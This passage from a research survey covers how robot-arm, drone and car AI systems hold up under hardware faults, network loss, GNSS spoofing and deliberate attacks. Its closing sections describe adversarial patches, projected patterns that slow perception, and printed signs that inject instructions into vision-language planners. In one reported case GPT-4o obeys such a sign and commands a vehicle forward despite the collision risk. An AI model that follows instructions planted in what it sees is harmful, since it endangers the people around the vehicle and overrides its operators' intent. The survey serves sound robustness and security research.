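In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 22 faults affecting images, instructions, arm-position signals, motor commands and the scene. They tested each fault at three levels, with 200 runs per fault and level. Overall, the models kept between 50 and 65 per cent of their normal success rates. Blocking part of the image did the most damage, cutting success to 33 per cent of normal on average, even though the blocked areas were random rather than adversarial.

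Performance again varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With motion blur, one model kept 2 per cent of its normal performance and another kept 69 per cent. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5 per cent, while five of the other models lost far less. OpenVLA-OFT may complete some tasks without an instruction, but irrelevant text can still make it fail almost every time.

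LIBERO-MOR is more useful for comparing faults with one another than for estimating how much performance survives, because something other than the faults may have lowered all the faulty runs' scores. The model π0.5 succeeded in 97 per cent of fault-free runs but in no more than 76 per cent with any fault at its mildest setting. With JPEG compression at quality 90, which barely alters a picture, it succeeded in only 74.5 per cent. Mild faults in LIBERO-RIG had very little effect on the same model.

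The two benchmarks' results conflict most clearly on errors in the arm's reported position. In LIBERO-RIG, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94.7 per cent of runs with errors of about 5 centimetres and 8 degrees. In LIBERO-MOR, it succeeded in 52 per cent of runs with errors of 1 centimetre and 5 degrees, and in 11.5 per cent with errors of 5 centimetres and 15 degrees.

An extra experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests a possible explanation. In their main benchmark, they corrupted only the position report that the model reads, while the motor controller kept the true position. When they gave the controller the false position too, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Spatial tasks fell to 47 per cent at an error of 2 centimetres. A broken joint sensor would normally give false readings to both the model and the controller, so the harmless result in the main benchmark understates the danger. But this doesn't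 settle the conflict, because Chen and colleagues also describe their fault as a change to the model's input. Their larger angular errors and different software settings may account for some of the difference.

The position test also shows why activation matters. NORA and MolmoAct scored the same with and without the false positions because their code never passes the arm's position to the network. X-VLA, which relies on it, dropped from 97.6 to 77.7 per cent at the highest level. NORA and MolmoAct are therefore immune to this fault, but their scores don't measure how a model handles a false position when it receives one.

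### Why training on altered images helps only some faults

A natural remedy is to train the model on the same kinds of altered images. Fei and colleagues did this with more than 20,000 successful demonstrations replayed under changed conditions, and success with a moved camera rose by 37.2 points to 92.8 per cent. Cui and colleagues later tested the retrained model on their hardware faults. These are its average success rates over all five levels:

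| Fault | OpenVLA-OFT | After training on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera moved | 0.590 | 0.787 |
| Fixed camera twisted | 0.701 | 0.867 |
| Wrist camera displaced | 0.730 | 0.723 |
| Robot base moved | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Commands carried out in a rotated frame | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Wrong command rate | 0.661 | 0.653 |

Training on altered images teaches the network to choose the same movement when the picture looks different. With a calibration fault, the first picture is the same as a healthy robot's, but the network needs to choose a different command because the arm will carry out "left" as "left and slightly forward". The network could only detect this from later images, which show that the arm didn't move as commanded. Demonstrations in which every command works as intended contain no examples of that correction.

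Visibility is only part of the explanation. A displaced wrist camera changes the images, but the retrained model did no better with it because the training had varied only the fixed camera. The benefit therefore seems largely confined to the changes in the training data. There was some transfer in LIBERO-Plus itself, where success from starting poses absent from the training data rose by 8.6 points, though only to 30.3 per cent.

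Extra training can also make a model worse at other tasks. In a small pilot, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on randomly altered camera set-ups. The model improved on camera faults in the two groups of short tasks that supplied the training data, but not on faults that don't show in the camera images. Its success rate on LIBERO-10 without faults fell to 0.69. A second mixture of training data raised this to 0.85 but lost most of the improvement on camera faults.

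The way a model expresses its movements may matter more for calibration faults. X-VLA outputs a target position for the hand, while most of the others output a relative step. It averaged 0.968 with rotated commands and 0.976 without a fault. If the arm drifts on the way to a fixed target, the next command can correct the error, while errors in relative steps can add up. X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and in how many movements it predicts at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It did badly when the fixed camera moved, averaging 0.295.

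### When a higher severity level does less damage

Success usually falls as faults become more severe. Cui and colleagues compared 304 combinations of model, task group and fault across five severity levels, leaving out the command rate. In 222 of them, success never rose from one level to the next. In the other 82, it rose at least once. Many of these rises were small enough to be chance, but some were not.

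The command rate was the most extreme case. Its five levels are 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 commands a second, while the models trained at 20. On the Spatial tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6 per cent of runs at level 4 (5 commands a second) and 90.4 per cent at level 5 (100 commands a second). In one logged example, the arm completed about 17 per cent of each requested movement before the next command replaced it, so the models learn to request larger movements than the task requires. At 5 commands a second, the arm completes about 64 per cent and overshoots. OpenVLA-OFT also moves for 1.6 seconds between observations at that rate. Updating its observations every 0.4 seconds raised its retained performance from 0.10 to 0.80.

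Cui and colleagues chose this order deliberately and tell readers to rely on the rate itself, but their averages for each level still include the fault. Without it, the average over faults at level 4 would be about 0.638 instead of 0.594.

They left another timing fault, a 400-millisecond delay in commands, out of the score. In a pilot, it cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97 per cent to 1 per cent, the worst result of any fault they measured. Software that waits for the arm to settle before asking for a new plan removes the problem, so they judged that the test measured that software and not the model. Waiting works in LIBERO because nothing moves unless the arm touches it. An arm picking items off a moving conveyor belt could not wait in this way.

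Other reversals have no confirmed explanation. Cosmos Policy, a model that also predicts video, succeeded in 70.6 per cent of Object tasks when the fixed camera moved by 20 degrees, 83.2 per cent at 35 degrees and 91.2 per cent at 50 degrees. The workspace slides out of the fixed camera's view at the larger angles, so the model may have relied more on its wrist camera. A slightly wrong view could then mislead it more than a useless one, but nobody has tested this. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 succeeded in 75.5 per cent of runs with one irrelevant object on the table and 93 per cent with five. With 200 runs at each level, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The general drop in LIBERO-MOR's faulty runs may explain part of it.

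LIBERO-Plus mostly avoids reversals because it defines a task's difficulty by how many of four reference models solve it. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four solve and level 5 those that none solves, so these models must score 100 per cent at level 1 and zero at level 5, however large the physical change. The scale shows which tasks were hard for these four models, and different tasks could be hard for a newer model.

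A level number alone is therefore a poor basis for approving a robot, and comparing levels between an arm and a car adds a further problem. A tester who tried only level 5 of the command-rate fault would pass π0.5 and miss its failure at 5 commands a second. Limits in physical units are a safer basis. Cui and colleagues also report the largest change each model tolerates before its success first drops below 80 per cent. For π0.5, that is a camera moved by 10 degrees or a base moved by 5 centimetres.

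The direction of a change also needs recording. Replayed demonstrations succeeded at least 89 per cent as often as usual with worn gripper pads, but only 37 to 72 per cent as often with the most oversized pads. Averaging the results for both directions would overstate the risk of worn pads and understate that of oversized ones.

### Adapting while the arm is working

Training in advance can't cover every fault, so another approach is to adjust the model during the task. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, do this with a method called SALT. It uses the part of each action chunk that the arm hasn't yet carried out:

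1. At each look, SALT compares the new image features with the previous ones. A change larger than any expected in normal runs switches adaptation on for the rest of the task.
2. It takes the unused end of the previous chunk. These movements cover the same moments as the start of the new chunk, but the model planned them before the image went bad.
3. It adjusts a small set of the model's parameters so that the prediction from the bad image moves closer to the old plan.
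4. The model predicts the chunk again and the arm carries out the first part. The new unused end becomes the target at the next look.

The old plan is a reasonable guide. Across 1,000 fault onsets, it was typically half as far from the model's clean-image prediction as the corrupted-image prediction was.

The team tested two models on LIBERO-10 with five kinds of severe blur and fog. SALT raised average success from 43.9 to 53.2 per cent for SmolVLA and from 58.7 to 66.0 per cent for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, recovering about a third of the success each model had lost to the faults. Fault-free performance changed by a point or less. The gains varied by fault. SmolVLA improved from 25 to 43 per cent with Gaussian blur but only from 56.5 to 58.5 per cent with glass-like distortion.

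The old plan seems essential, because SmolVLA did slightly worse when it trained on its own current predictions than it did with no adaptation. Better targets would add little, since SmolVLA reached only 56.9 per cent even when the researchers supplied the prediction from a clean image, which a working robot wouldn't have. For GR00T, a simpler method that selects chunks consistent with earlier ones, without changing the model, reached 63.1 per cent and achieved more than half of SALT's gain.

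SALT also depends on the task starting with good images. If the lens was dirty from the start, there is no sound plan to return to. Dirt that builds up slowly may never produce a jump large enough to trigger SALT. The method would probably not help with a miscalibrated arm either, because the plan from before the fault would contain the same unsuitable commands.

### Evidence from a physical arm

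All three benchmarks ran in simulation, and LIBERO-RIG used only one type of arm. SALT provides a limited check on real hardware. Lee and colleagues trained SmolVLA for tabletop tasks on an SO-101 arm and disrupted its view while it worked. SALT raised average task progress from 0.46 to 0.61 when they corrupted the camera stream digitally, and from 0.51 to 0.62 when they switched off the lights or covered a camera.

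Task progress gives credit for partly finished work, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the simulated success rates. They do support the finding that an old plan can help when the images suddenly deteriorate, but they provide little evidence about the benchmarks' other results, because the arm's cameras stayed in place and its calibration and joint sensors worked normally. A similar test of those faults would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could remount the camera 20 degrees away, or rotate the commands by 10 degrees in software, and compare the losses with the 52 and 19 per cent that LIBERO-RIG found in simulation.

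## Packet loss, delay and false position signals in drones

A factory arm is normally wired to its controller, but a drone often depends on a radio link, which becomes less reliable with distance, behind buildings and near other transmitters. The drone usually determines its position from radio signals too, sent by navigation satellites.

The effect of a bad link depends on how designers split the work between the drone and the ground. A pilot's commands may stop arriving, or the pilot may lose the video. A surveying drone may lose the corrections that a ground station sends to improve the accuracy of its satellite position from metres to centimetres. If the AI model runs on another computer, the drone can lose its agent.

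*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tiny real drone controlled by a learned policy on a separate computer. The policy sent commands for total thrust and rotation rates, and a simple on-board controller tracked those rates. The on-board controller keeps the drone stable, but it has no route to follow when the commands stop.

### Late, missing and out-of-date messages

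*Loss* means that a packet, a single message on the network, never arrives. *Delay* is the time between sending and arrival, and *jitter* is the variation in that delay. Enough jitter causes *reordering*, where packets arrive in the wrong order. A drone that follows whichever command arrived last may then replace a new command with an old one. Loss can also become delay, because many network protocols resend lost packets.

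All of these can leave an agent with stale data. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) measures staleness as an age that grows by one time slot whenever no packet arrives. When a packet does arrive, the age resets to the time since the sender made the measurement. Suppose a drone expects a position report every 50 milliseconds, and each report is 80 milliseconds old on arrival. After three losses in a row, its newest report is 80 + 3 × 50 = 230 milliseconds old. At 10 metres a second, the drone has moved 2.3 metres since that measurement.

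Data sent frequently can still arrive late. In *JuggleRL* (2025), a real drone learned to juggle a ball, and its software published velocity readings 200 times a second. The readings arrived late and in steps until the team switched to a lighter protocol that carried only the essential motion data.

Packet loss can affect both the measurements a controller receives and the commands it sends. Aqabakee, Behnia and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems*, tested a learned controller under both kinds of loss. If each link independently loses 10 per cent of its packets, 19 per cent of control cycles lack a measurement, a command or both (1 − 0.9²). Their controller compensates by learning a model of the system it controls. The test cases included power-system stability but no drones.

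### What a drone does in the meantime

The simplest response to missing data is to hold the last command, but the risk depends on the command. Repeating "fly to this point" is fairly harmless, whereas a drone that keeps rotating at 60 degrees a second tilts by 15 degrees in a quarter of a second. A drone can also predict the missing data, hover, or return to its base. Hovering and returning can serve as the trusted fallback in a Simplex design, but both usually need a reliable position, and returning also needs a clear route and enough battery.

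Many drones combine these responses, such as by holding a command briefly, then hovering, then flying home. Testers have to record each response and when it begins, because the same outage may be harmless to one drone and crash another.

Drones can also learn to avoid outages. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Enhanced Multi-Agent DRL for UAV-Assisted Wireless Networks with Limited Communications* (2026) trains drones with a penalty that grows with the time since they last connected to the base station. The penalty makes them fly closer to the station to report, and the designers have to weigh fresher information against the amount of data the drones relay.

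### Why a 10 per cent loss rate doesn't specify a test

Suppose a remote model sends a drone 20 commands a second and the link loses 10 per cent of them. One lost command leaves a gap of 0.1 seconds between the commands that arrive. Five lost in a row leave a gap of 0.3 seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 4.5 metres.

A run of five or more lost commands begins when one command arrives and the next five don't. If the losses are independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = 0.000009. At 72,000 commands an hour, that gives about 0.65 runs an hour.

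Radio losses often come in bursts, for example while a drone is behind a building. A simple model of this has two states. In the good state every packet arrives, and in the bad state the link loses every packet. If the link has a 0.2 probability of leaving the bad state after each packet, bursts average 1/0.2 = 5 packets. The number of long bursts then follows in three steps:

1. The link loses 7,200 commands an hour in bursts averaging five, which makes 1,440 bursts.
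2. A burst lasts for five or more packets if the link stays in the bad state four times after the first loss. The probability is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096.
3. Multiplying 1,440 by 0.4096 gives about 590 long bursts an hour.

| | Independent losses | Losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Commands lost per hour | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Average run of losses | 1.1 | 5 |
| Runs of five or more per hour | 0.65 | 590 |
| Runs of 20 or more per hour | Practically none | 21 |

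A drone that crashes after five missed commands in a row would often survive an hour of the first test. In the second, it would typically crash within seconds, because a long burst of losses begins every six seconds on average. Testers therefore have to state the sending rate and how long outages last, as well as the mean loss rate. These values should preferably come from recordings of real flights, because a real link may lose only some packets in its bad state.

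Information about the distribution of delays can also improve the controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, cites work in which controllers that used this information outperformed simpler ones.

### Teams that predict missing messages

Much of the research on communication limits in teams of learned agents concerns scarce bandwidth, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025). In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) studied lost messages instead. They tested teams of two to four simulated agents on five tasks and varied the message delivery rate from 100 per cent to zero. In one task, an agent sees the target but not its own position, while its partner sees the agents' positions but not the target.

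When a message goes missing, a neural network predicts its contents. The usual training method gives every moment equal weight. Kafadar and colleagues gave more weight to moments when the agents' actions turned out better than expected, so that the network would learn mainly from behaviour the agents were likely to repeat.

With the usual predictor, performance collapsed in three of the five tasks when fewer than 40 per cent of messages arrived. In the target task, the average score was −24.4 when every message arrived, −35.9 when 20 per cent did and −102.6 when none did (scores nearer zero are better). With the new predictor, the scores were −24.3, −26.3 and −37.5.

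Scores in the other two tasks hardly changed even without messages. In one of them, a moving agent can't see its goal and depends on a partner to guide it, so it is surprising that the score was −27.0 without messages and −27.2 with all of them. The result doesn't show whether prediction replaced the messages or the agents had never learned to use them. The robot arms that ignored their position readings posed the same problem.

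Losses in these tests were independent of one another. With 20 per cent delivery, outages last five time steps on average, as in the burst example above, but an average of only 1.25 messages arrive between outages, compared with 45 packets on the bursty link. The experiment therefore covers long outages, but not a link that works well for seconds at a time and then drops out. Kafadar and colleagues list losses that cluster in time, larger teams and real drones as future work.

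### Language models on a 6G network

Language models can work at a higher level and plan a whole mission. *α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tests this with 6G, the mobile network generation the industry expects around 2030. The missions include surveys, inspections and deliveries, each written as a dialogue of 8 to 12 turns between a drone agent and a simulated human supervisor. The agent can call tools to read telemetry (the drone's reported state), set a waypoint or switch on a sensor. It can also message other drones, most often to avoid collisions.

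Every turn includes a description of the network: its delay, jitter, loss, data rate, the load on a nearby server and the type of service in use. Across more than 113,000 generated dialogues, the three service types had these averages:

| 6G service type | Delay | Jitter | Loss | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low delay and high reliability | 7.2 ms | 1.1 ms | 0.06% | 95 Mbps |
| High data rate | 21.5 ms | 4.7 ms | 0.64% | 608 Mbps |
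| Many small devices | 73.0 ms | 17.1 ms | 2.39% | 2.3 Mbps |

The benchmark classes a turn as "hard" if the delay exceeds 40 milliseconds, loss reaches 1 per cent, the data rate falls below 5 megabits a second or the server load exceeds 80 per cent. A good agent should then adapt, for example by switching to the low-delay service, buffering commands or postponing sensor use.

Six measures, which Ferrag and colleagues call pillars, make up the score. The last column gives the range across the 16 models in the main results:

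| Pillar | Weight | What earns points | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | 0.30 | A completed mission in a valid format | 0.977–1.000 |
| Safety policy | 0.20 | Respecting altitude limits, no-fly zones, separation and minimum battery | 0.880–1.000 |
| Tool consistency | 0.20 | A matching result for every tool call or message to another drone | 1.000 |
| Interaction quality | 0.15 | A short, orderly dialogue that refers to earlier results | 0.944–1.000 |
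| Network robustness | 0.10 | Few hard turns, and suitable changes in behaviour during them | 0.785–0.937 |
| Communication cost | 0.05 | Little text and few tool calls | 0.469–0.996 |

The test covered 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot. The paper describes the test as both 50 dialogues per model and 50 per scenario, but the scores fit 50 per model. On that reading, 13 of the 16 models completed every mission for which they produced a valid dialogue, and the other three failed one mission each, so the missions were too easy to show differences between the models.

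The final scores still differ enormously because the benchmark multiplies the weighted average by three factors for invalid dialogues and repeated attempts:

| Model | Weighted average of pillars | Final score | Network robustness | Seconds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.855 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.871 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.976 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 89.6 |
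| GPT-5.1 Chat | 0.991 | 0.825 | 0.917 | 19.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.953 | 0.715 | 0.937 | 115.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 0.986 | 0.514 | 0.932 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.963 | 0.460 | 0.890 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.952 | 0.174 | 0.785 | 119.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last mainly because 48 per cent of its dialogues were still invalid after up to three attempts. These failures lower two of the three factors to 0.52, so the benchmark penalises them twice. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's main table gives a final score of 0.963, but that is the model's average before the penalties. The text gives 0.460, which is consistent with the model's efficiency scores.

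The network had very little influence on the ranking. Network robustness has a weight of 0.10, so the gap between the best and worst models on that pillar changes the weighted average by only 0.015. Models also lose points on this pillar for time spent in hard conditions, so a model can score worse simply because its network was worse. Ferrag and colleagues report that network robustness drops by up to 30 to 40 per cent in degraded conditions, but they don't give each model's results separately for good and bad networks, so retained performance can't be calculated.

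A more basic limitation is that the models were told about the bad network but didn't have to work over it. In the experiments, a model received the starting conditions and generated a complete dialogue without interruption from late packets, and software then checked the result. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model plans sensibly for a poor connection, but not whether a drone would survive one. It also gives packet loss as a single percentage for each turn, which doesn't show whether losses come in bursts.

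The models' own response times would matter much more in flight. Even if every dialogue had 12 turns, ChatGPT-4o, the fastest model, took about 0.9 seconds per turn, over 20 times the 40-millisecond limit for a hard network. Kimi K2 Thinking took at least 26 seconds per turn. A drone would need another controller to fly it between answers, and a few extra milliseconds of network delay would make little difference to the language model's work.

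A follow-up, *α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), added 20,000 attack scenarios to these missions and tested 23 models. The attacks altered only what the agent observed. Overall scores ranged from 12.9 to 57.1 per cent. Many models raised an alert promptly, typically in the same turn. Prompt detection is a poor guide to whether the drone will be safe, however, because the models were much worse at identifying the weakness behind the attack and did not consistently respond safely.

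### Jamming and false positions

Jamming overpowers satellite signals, so a receiver loses its position or calculates a less accurate one. A lost position is normally an explicit fault, meaning one that the receiver reports. Spoofing uses counterfeit signals to make the receiver calculate a false position. This can be a silent fault because the false position looks like normal data. A spoofed drone that tries to return to base may fly somewhere else.

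Field data on GNSS jamming and spoofing are scarce because the law generally forbids transmitting such signals. Jammertest, an organised trial in Bleik, Norway, is an exception. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports measurements from the 2024 event, where jamming greatly reduced a receiver's accuracy. The receiver returned to normal quickly after a spoofing test ended, but a drone could have travelled a long way off course before then.

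Telling jamming from spoofing can be difficult. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) tested four low-cost receivers at Jammertest. In two kinds of jamming, one receiver's classification accuracy fell to 50 per cent because it mistook jamming for spoofing. The distinction matters because a drone may still be able to use a position made inaccurate by jamming, but should discard a false one produced by spoofing.

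The drone then needs another source of position. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) discusses motion sensors and cameras as cross-checks. Motion sensor errors grow over time, and cameras need surroundings with recognisable features.

A false position that drifts away gradually is harder to detect than one that jumps suddenly. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, simulated a gradual drift with a drone that had learned to reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. During training, the drone had also learned to estimate how well the rest of a flight would go. In normal flights, this estimate settled near zero as the drone approached its goal. After the attack began, the estimate stayed low, and the mission ended in an emergency landing.

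The detector continuously estimates how long ago the pattern of these values last changed, and raises an alarm when the change was most likely very recent. Over 20 test flights, it was almost perfectly accurate. Two simpler methods often missed the attack, and a neural network trained on normal flights raised more false alarms.

Panda and Guo describe their detector as timely but give no delay in seconds, so readers can't calculate how far off course the drone would be when the alarm sounded. In the reported set-up, the attack began at 100 seconds. Strong wind or an unfamiliar obstacle might lower the same estimates, so the detector would need tests with both before an alarm could count as evidence of spoofing.

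A group of drones can check for false position signals by comparing positions with one another, but this fails if the signals shift the whole group together. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, instead look for curvature in the incoming wave. Satellites are so distant that their signals reach a small group as an almost flat wave, while counterfeit signals from nearby arrive as a slightly curved one. In the simulated attack, the curvature changed the measured distances across a 90-metre group by 20 to 40 centimetres.

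With 16 simulated drones in straight flight, Park and Yoo's test detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of 10-second windows. An earlier countermeasure detected it in at most 5 per cent. If the windows were independent, the first alarm would take 17 to 77 seconds on average, and longer if conditions that hide the attack in one window persist into the next. When the formation turned and the drones had receivers that measure speed precisely, the test detected the attack in every window. A group of drones could therefore turn deliberately to check whether a position is false, though Park and Yoo have not yet tried the method on real drones.

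## Deliberate attacks on what a system sees

An attacker can manipulate a camera image to produce a chosen effect on a system, much as someone can spoof a drone's position. A printed pattern next to a robot arm, a projector aimed at a wall or a paper sign at the roadside can change the image without any access to the system's software. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. False telemetry from a power grid can also mislead a system, but the attacks in this section all work through a camera.

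### Why a search finds what chance misses

An attacker searches for the input that does the most harm, whereas random faults, such as mud on a lens, are drawn from a distribution. Adaptive stress testing also searches, but it gives more weight to probable disturbances, and an attacker has no reason to care how rarely a pattern occurs by chance.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculated how much an attacker gains by searching. They considered Gaussian noise, which shifts every value in a picture by a small random amount. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, the distance from a picture to the nearest error is

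d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the typical shift in each value and μ is the share of noisy pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, which is −2.33 for 1 per cent. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The noise moves the picture much further, typically by σ × √n for a picture with n values. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, have 3,072 values, so the noise moves them by about 5.54. Random changes of that size fool the classifier once in a hundred tries, while a change about a twenty-fourth as large fools it every time if it is in exactly the right direction. This is because the noise spreads over 3,072 directions, and very little of it pushes the picture towards the boundary.

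The formula also shows why a low failure rate under noise is poor reassurance, since cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only increases the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to about 0.48. Neural networks aren't linear, but in the image classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested, most of the nearest errors they could find were at roughly the distance the formula predicts.

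### What a threat model has to state

An attack's success rate means little without a description of the opponent, which security researchers call a threat model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which attacks vision-language-action models with a patch, sets one out clearly. The table follows it, except for the limit on attempts, which is an invented example:

| Entry | Example for a robot arm |
|---|---|
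| Knowledge | Either the model's full details (white-box) or only the movements it predicts (black-box) |
| Access | One patch in the camera's view, but no access to the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction |
| Allowed change | Any pattern, within a limited part of the image |
| Goal | Make the arm perform a movement the attacker has chosen |
| Attempts | 1,000 trial images beforehand, then one patch on the day |

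An attacker who only wants a robot arm to fail has many more ways to succeed than one who wants it to make a particular movement, so success rates for the two goals aren't comparable. Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker is allowed, because the attacker can use the result of each one to improve the next.

In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't query the target develops the attack on a similar public model, called a surrogate, and hopes it also works on the target. This is the most realistic kind of attack on commercial products because manufacturers keep their models secret.

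### Patches in front of robot arms

A patch or altered object can hide something real, make the software detect something that isn't there, or change where it expects an object to move. Delecki and colleagues' test with 15 missing laser points showed that prediction can be very sensitive to small changes.

Patches have been highly effective against simulated robot arms. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a patch on the arm itself made a vision-language-action model fail every LIBERO task, and a patch on an object made it fail 94.6 per cent of the long ones. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch attack that requires no knowledge of the model's architecture or the type of arm. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) extends patch attacks to world action models, a newer family of robot models.

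Laboratory tests on real arms are smaller. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, mounted in the workspace of an arm controlled by OpenVLA. With 50 trials per condition, success fell from 72 to 12 per cent on one task (retained performance of 0.17) and from 58 to 8 per cent on another (0.14). The patch faced the camera almost directly, which probably helped the attack.

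In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a black-box patch made a real robot fail all nine trials, three on each of three tasks. That is too few trials to show that the attack always works, since one that succeeds only 75 per cent of the time would produce the same result in about one in 13 such experiments. The paper also explains why patches tend to be weaker outside simulation. Real scenes have more clutter, blur and distorted perspective, and a real robot smooths its movements, which can partly compensate for a bad decision.

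As a control, these tests need a non-adversarial patch of the same size, because unfamiliar objects can disturb a robot model even if they aren't designed to.

### Production cars that resisted

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered road signs consistently fooled a commercial car's camera system in real driving conditions. Later tests on more cars suggest this result doesn't generalise well.

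Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the software. They developed each attack on two surrogate models. On research models, the attacks succeeded 60.5 to 98.7 per cent of the time. The team then drove four recent production cars from popular brands at 5 miles an hour past stop signs and speed limit signs on the roof of a car park.

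Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five combinations of car and sign and 30 attack set-ups. Two set-ups worked in all three of their runs, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer attacks in the original papers.

That average understates the danger to one of the cars. Both successful set-ups hid the stop sign from the same model, so an attacker able to try all six on that car would find one that works every time. Counted this way, one of the five combinations was vulnerable.

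Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs may be a major reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past its position, even if the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. If there are five such moments and an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working at each, it hides a real sign 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵) but gets a fake sign accepted 97 per cent of the time.

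However, memory can't explain the differences between the cars, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that missed its stop sign had memory. Differences between the detection models, which the manufacturers don't disclose, may matter more.

Driving slowly also gives a camera more chances to see a sign, so hiding attacks might work better at normal speeds. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. But that figure is based on the total sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

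### Attacks that slow perception down

An attacker can also delay the software's answers without changing them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *SlowPerception* by projecting patterns onto surfaces near a car. The software mistook the patterns for large numbers of objects.

Driving software must match the objects it detects in each frame with those it is already tracking. With K detections and M tracked objects, the work grows in proportion to K × M², so doubling both multiplies the work by eight. When Ma and colleagues added the patterns digitally to recorded drives, the average number of tracked objects rose from 26 to about 2,700, and the average processing time rose from 0.037 to 8.26 seconds.

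They then used a real projector in a car park and filmed the scene from the viewpoint of a turning car. Processing these videos took 2.5 seconds on average, ranging from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds depending on the tracking software, scene and computer. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 21 metres in 2.5 seconds.

The collision tests took place in simulators. Ma and colleagues added a delay based on that of the least affected tracker, which lagged by about 0.9 seconds on average in the car park. In 58 of 60 runs, the simulated car hit another vehicle or ignored a stop sign. This shows that such a delay is dangerous, but nobody drove a car through the projected patterns.

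The attack also depends on full knowledge of the object detector. Patterns developed on one detector caused almost no delay in two others, whose processing times were 0.021 and 0.029 seconds. A version developed on three detectors delayed all three by seconds, but Ma and colleagues didn't test it on a fourth. Processing in a car with a secret detector might therefore be much harder to slow down.

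This kind of attack is easy to notice because a monitor can time each processing cycle. The monitor can switch to a fallback when a cycle takes too long, but the attacker could still force the car to stop.

### Signs that a model obeys

Some robots use vision-language models as planners, and these models read text in images. An attacker can therefore place a written instruction in the scene, which the model may follow. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from the data rather than the user.

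Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed and digital signs on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. The attacker could query the model and knew its task and standing instructions, but not its internal workings. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose what the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that played no part in the design of the signs:

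| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Car choosing a manoeuvre | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Real robot vehicle, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Real robot vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

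In the laboratory test, a second vehicle blocked the way and the attacker wanted the model to continue. Burbano and colleagues photographed the scene with the robot's camera and recorded the model's commands, so the rates count dangerous commands, not collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still gave the command to proceed, citing the sign.

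The attack's success depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the exact image in advance. In the landing task, signs designed for one image worked on GPT-4o 84.4 per cent of the time, but this fell to 48.4 per cent on new images. Signs designed to work across several images succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time, and 71.4 per cent on new images.

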